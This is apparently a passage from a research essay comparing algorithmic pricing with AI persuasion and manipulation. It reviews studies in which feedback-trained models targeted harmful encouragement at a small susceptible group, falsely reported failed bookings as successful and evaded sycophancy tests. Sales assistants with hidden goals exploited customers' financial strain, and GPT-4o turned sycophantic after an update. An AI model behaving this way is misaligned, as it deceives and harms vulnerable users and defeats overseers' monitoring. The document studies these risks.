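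The programs also directly controlled something valuable. A pricing program sets what the customer must pay, and a trading program's sale is binding once someone accepts it. A person asked to approve the sale of Accenture's shares for a cent would have refused, but the shares could sell at that price because markets at the time accepted offers at absurd prices, known as stub quotes, and orders to sell at any price could reach them.

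### Where the comparison with recommenders fails

A recommender has speed, scale and feedback, but its control is less direct than that of a pricing or trading algorithm. It selects what people see, and can harm their politics only through what they then think and do. They may ignore a post or argue with it, while a driver with an empty tank has fewer ways to avoid a high fuel price.

Score and harm are also much more closely linked in pricing than in content feeds. When a program earns more by raising prices above the competitive level, much of the extra profit is money that customers have lost, so maximising profit favours overcharging them. More clicks don't necessarily mean more harm, since a person may click more because a feed has radicalised them or because it has shown them a good gardening channel.

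Pricing is also an easier learning problem than changing someone's politics. Calvano's programs met the same 225 situations repeatedly, and the effect of undercutting appeared within a few periods. A recommender's effect on a user's politics might take months to appear, and the recommender can't observe the user's views. The programs' success at learning to discourage a rival is therefore weak evidence that a recommender could learn to change a user's views.

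Pricing algorithms are also easier to test than recommenders. Calvano and colleagues point out that a competition authority could demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a close copy of the firm's market. To test a recommender that way, a regulator would need simulated users and would have to decide in advance how a feed changes them.

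## Experiments that vary what a system knows about a person

The pricing programs in the previous section raised prices without any description of a customer, so a system doesn't need a model of people to cost them money. Researchers can test how much such a model would add to the harm by giving one copy of a system information about a person, withholding it from another copy, and comparing the results. Most such experiments have used large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to write from enormous collections of text.

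A language model that is given no details about a person still has general knowledge of how people respond, because its training text includes arguments, advertisements, advice columns and psychology papers. These experiments therefore measure what a personal profile adds to that general knowledge. A recommender trained only on clicks is closer to the reverse, since it has a long record of one individual's clicks but no information about why anybody clicks.

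### Debates with and without a profile

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people take part in ten-minute debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each debated either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these details to make its arguments more convincing. Participants argued for a side chosen at random and rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

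The table compares the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent's side. The baseline is a human opponent without personal data.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81% | +26% to +161% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +22% | −16% to +77% |
| Human with personal data | −16% | −42% to +23% |

An 81 per cent increase in the odds means that when GPT-4 with personal data and a human debater were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64 per cent of the time (1.81 / 2.81).

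Testing whether personal data helped requires comparing GPT-4 with and without them. It is not enough that only the result with the data is statistically significant. The original article reported a significant difference between the two because of a calculation error. In their *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi and colleagues put the increase in odds at 49 per cent, with an interval from −3 to +128 per cent. The data may therefore have made no difference, or may have more than doubled the odds. The researchers now say that this comparison alone cannot establish that personalisation helped.

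The experiment had 150 debates for each kind of GPT-4 opponent, which was too few to settle the matter. If personal data really raised the odds by 10 per cent, researchers would need about 21 times as many debates for that increase to equal two standard errors.

### Personal information among other improvements

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested personalisation on a far larger scale. They had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 UK adults on 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after.

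The researchers supplied personal information in three ways. The simplest was to add the participant's initial opinion, and their explanation of it, to the model's instructions. The other two also used nine facts about the participant, such as age, education and political party. In one, the researchers fine-tuned a model on past conversations that included this information, and in the other they used it to train a separate program that chose between possible replies.

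Across all three methods, personal information made conversations 0.43 points more persuasive (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any study. The average version of the AI moved opinions by 9.4 points, so personal information added about 5 per cent to its effect, less than other changes did.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.43 |
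| Program that picks the most persuasive reply, with developers' own models | 0.63 |
| Ten times the computing power in initial training (estimated from the trend) | 1.59 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Program that picks the most persuasive reply, with open-source models | 2.32 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

Instructing models to use facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies, ahead of storytelling and appeals to a person's moral values. It also led models to make more checkable claims. Across the strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion.

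The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The 81 per cent in the debate experiment comes from comparing GPT-4 with human opponents, while the 0.43 points comes from comparing language models with and without personal information. When the debate experiment is also used to compare GPT-4 with and without personal information, the interval easily includes a small gain.

The format of the debates may also have made personal data more useful there. Salvi and colleagues had GPT-4 write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it could make few arguments and choosing the right one mattered more. Their participants also defended an assigned side, so what they wrote revealed little about their own opinions. Participants in the larger study gave their own views, so a model without a profile could still learn about them during the conversation. Neither study tested these explanations.

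Other results are mixed too. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that personalised appeals for donations raised more than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worst in both. Wrong information about people can be worse than none, as it was in the competition to steer their choices. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that several large studies have found that tailoring messages adds little benefit over a strong generic prompt. The evidence is also thin, as only one of the studies reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) had explicitly tested personalisation.

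### General knowledge of how people respond

The program that picked replies tests the effect of general knowledge about people. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the program chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. The program explicitly models people, and it can work without information about the individual beyond what they have said in the conversation.

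With this program, a small open-source model moved opinions by about 9 points instead of about 6, which made it at least as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive past conversations did not make them significantly more persuasive. For open-source models, predicting people's reactions in general increased persuasion about five times as much as using personal information did. The advantage nearly disappeared for the developers' own models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies were too similar for choosing between them to matter much. The models may also have already contained much of what the program had learned.

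A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with people who persuade as a sport or for a living. Across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, the AI was more persuasive than each group.

| Human persuaders | AI's advantage (points) |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 8.2 |
| 87 people who did best in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
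| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching on the AI | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 5.9 |

The coached debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written in their place, but coaching did not make them significantly more persuasive. The AI normally answered in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' speed and length, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters fell to zero.

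If the AI had won mainly by understanding its listeners better, limiting how much it wrote would probably have left it with some advantage. Participants' ratings also suggest that better understanding was not the main reason it won. The limits lowered their ratings of the AI's arguments by about 12 points, but lowered their ratings of how well it understood them by only about 7. Human persuaders who said they had relied on stories, listening or their partner's values did no better than those who had relied on facts.

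The AI's advantage held on all ten issues and was significant in 45 of the 49 groups of participants that the researchers examined. Much the same approach worked on most people, and when people respond alike, information about the individual is less useful. But these experiments varied who persuaded and how fast, not how much the AI could find out about the listener, so they don't directly measure the value of a profile.

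The study also measured behaviour. Participants who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than a control group did. Those who talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years gave about 7 pence more. Neither effect was detectable when participants made a new decision about four and a half months later. The AI's effect on political attitudes shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation can therefore have a large immediate effect that mostly fades. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations would have a more lasting effect.

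### Learning to target 2 per cent of users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, rewarded a model only for users' approval. Unlike the models in the persuasion experiments, it had no instruction to persuade. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. It talked to simulated users, played by other language models, whose feedback resembled a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained it to give more replies like the approved ones and fewer like the others, and repeated the cycle.

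At first, harmful replies could win over every simulated user. Within a few cycles, the model was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. When a booking tool failed, the model told users that their booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it.

Another setting resembles Russell's fourth step on a very small scale. Simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. The simulation gave those who went ahead a good experience, so they rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. It changed what users did because this brought more reward one message later. But the researchers had written that reward into the simulation, as in the recommender simulations, and they call this set-up unrealistic.

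They then assumed, more plausibly, that most people would reject harmful encouragement from a chatbot therapist. Only 2 per cent of users now rewarded it. Each conversation came with a short description of the user, and the descriptions of susceptible users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to give everyone else ordinary advice. It also learned this when the descriptions did not reveal who was gullible, as long as they differed in some other way.

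A system that applies one rule to everyone would not have done this. Suppose most users approve of good advice 70 per cent of the time and harmful encouragement 10 per cent of the time, while the susceptible 2 per cent approve of good advice 30 per cent of the time and harmful encouragement 90 per cent of the time.

| Policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 69.2% |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 11.6% |
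| Harmful encouragement for susceptible users only | 70.4% |

An optimiser that applied one rule to all users would give good advice, because harmful encouragement would earn more approval only if more than half of them were susceptible. The majority's disapproval protects the susceptible minority until the system can tell the two groups apart. It can then target harmful encouragement at susceptible users, which raises approval by 1.2 percentage points. In a service with 100 million users, this small gain would come from harming two million people.

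A system that applies one rule to everyone can still do more damage overall when most people respond alike, as they do to high petrol prices. Telling people apart adds harms that a majority would have prevented under a single rule. The theory section's example, where half of the users are susceptible, works the same way, but Williams and colleagues show that training can find a far smaller group without a designer specifying whom to look for. Nobody built a component to identify susceptible users, so the system's model of them was implicit.

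The training was also almost entirely myopic. Each therapy conversation consisted of a single reply, so the model did not need to plan ahead to exploit anyone. When the researchers tried to optimise over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly.

The users were simulated, which is an obvious weakness. Real people do not come with a description of their character, although a chatbot may learn a lot about them from what they write or from stored memories of earlier conversations. Williams and colleagues argue that their result matters if even a small fraction of real users reward harmful replies. It seems likely that enough users reward flattery, but less certain that enough reward encouragement to take drugs.

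The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the Llama model. Adding standard safety examples did little to stop it in the therapy setting, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports that whether safety training helps or hurts depends on the design of the training environment. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models became better at this, but they also misrepresented products and spread disinformation more often.

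### Newer models with a hidden sales goal

A model with enough general knowledge may exploit people's weaknesses without any training on their feedback. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested this in 15 models, including recent ones from OpenAI and Google. Each model played a company's customer assistant. The researchers recorded which of two options it recommended by default, then gave it hidden instructions to get the customer to choose the other.

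In one case, an airline passenger who says money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. With no hidden goal, the assistant recommended the refund 20 times out of 20. When instructed to promote the voucher, it cited the passenger's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

To check that the models were using the weakness, the researchers paired each message with one that stated the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." They measured how much the hidden goal increased how often a model used the customer's situation as a reason to choose the promoted option, then subtracted the increase for the paired message. Among the nine open-source models, the difference was 10.4 percentage points for financial strain and 6.7 for emotional distress. It was slightly negative for customers who said they didn't understand the subject, and there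 was no effect for those with nobody to consult.

Fourteen of the 15 models followed the hidden goal, and 12 used distress or financial strain to support it. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted the company's option in at most 2.1 per cent of replies, whatever its instructions. A model can therefore have detailed knowledge of people without exploiting their weaknesses, and developers may be able to prevent such exploitation.

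The customers' messages came from prepared scenarios, so the experiment measures what models write, not how it affects people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which ran experiments with people in the US, the UK and India, measures manipulative behaviour and its effects separately. In a study with 10,101 participants that Jiang and colleagues cite, how often a model tried to manipulate did not reliably predict how well it succeeded. Jiang and colleagues also describe an experiment in which advisers based on GPT-4o had a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. Training a system on such ratings would therefore not have discouraged this behaviour.

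### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months after Williams and colleagues published their simulations, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT partly on the basis of users' approval. It began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

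The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said this and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes the company's first statement, which said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

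User approval also influenced the decision to launch. OpenAI had tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. In this documented case, a company's outer loop favoured a version that the company itself soon judged to be worse.

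The account shows that OpenAI added an approval signal to training and that the resulting model flattered people more. It doesn't show how much of the change the signal caused, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no experiment that removed only that signal. It also doesn't show targeting. OpenAI had seen memory worsen the flattery in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

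OpenAI mentions mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour as concerns, but reports no injuries, no survey of the people affected and no estimate of how many acted on bad advice. The update was fully in place for only a few days, which left little time for any slow change in its users to develop.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced sycophancy through every saved stage of training in models whose developers had published the whole process. It found that sycophancy arose mainly in the initial training on text and the subsequent fine-tuning on example answers, which disputes the common view that users' preferences are the main source. This fits with OpenAI's account if approval signals amplify an existing tendency. It also places more of the responsibility on developers, who choose the training text and the examples as well as the reward.

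### What a model of people adds

A system that knows about individuals can choose whom to target. It doesn't need to be a language model, since Facebook's advertising system already chose different audiences for different pictures. In the best evidence, using a person's profile makes a message only slightly more persuasive on average, but an average can hide harm concentrated on a few people. In the worked example above, telling users apart raised average approval by about 1 percentage point, and all of the harm fell on 2 per cent of users.

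General knowledge lets a system compose new messages. A recommender can only promote what somebody has written, so in Myanmar a person had to invent the story about weapons in mosques. A language model could write such a story and many variations of it. It can also mislead people without planning to. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Telling another model to fabricate information made it no more persuasive, which suggests that the errors were a by-product of making so many claims. In the 2026 experiments, people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims in the conversation.

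Adapting within a conversation draws on both kinds of knowledge. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written in advance, and those with GPT-4.5 were 52 per cent more persuasive. Some of this gain probably came from conversations containing more information. The adversaries trained on a model of human choice also adapted to each participant, but a fixed schedule of rewards had most of the same effect. Adapting therefore seems to increase a system's influence without being essential to it.

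The last capacity is avoiding detection, which a system can do without intending to hide. When 2 per cent of the users in training were susceptible, Williams and colleagues' therapy model scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests did not contain the cues that triggered its harmful behaviour. Even a reviewer who read 30 real conversations chosen at random would have a 55 per cent chance of seeing no susceptible user. A recommender that shows everyone the same harmful posts is much easier to catch.

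Filtering can make the harmful behaviour subtler. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but began discouraging people from travelling, which the filter missed. Outsiders also struggle to detect exploitation by the sales assistants. The detectors that Jiang and colleagues trained recognised exploitative replies with 79 per cent accuracy, where guessing would achieve 50, and general-purpose language models averaged at most 62. When a company had also told its assistant to hide the goal, the detectors could not reliably identify whether the company or the model itself was responsible for the recommendation.
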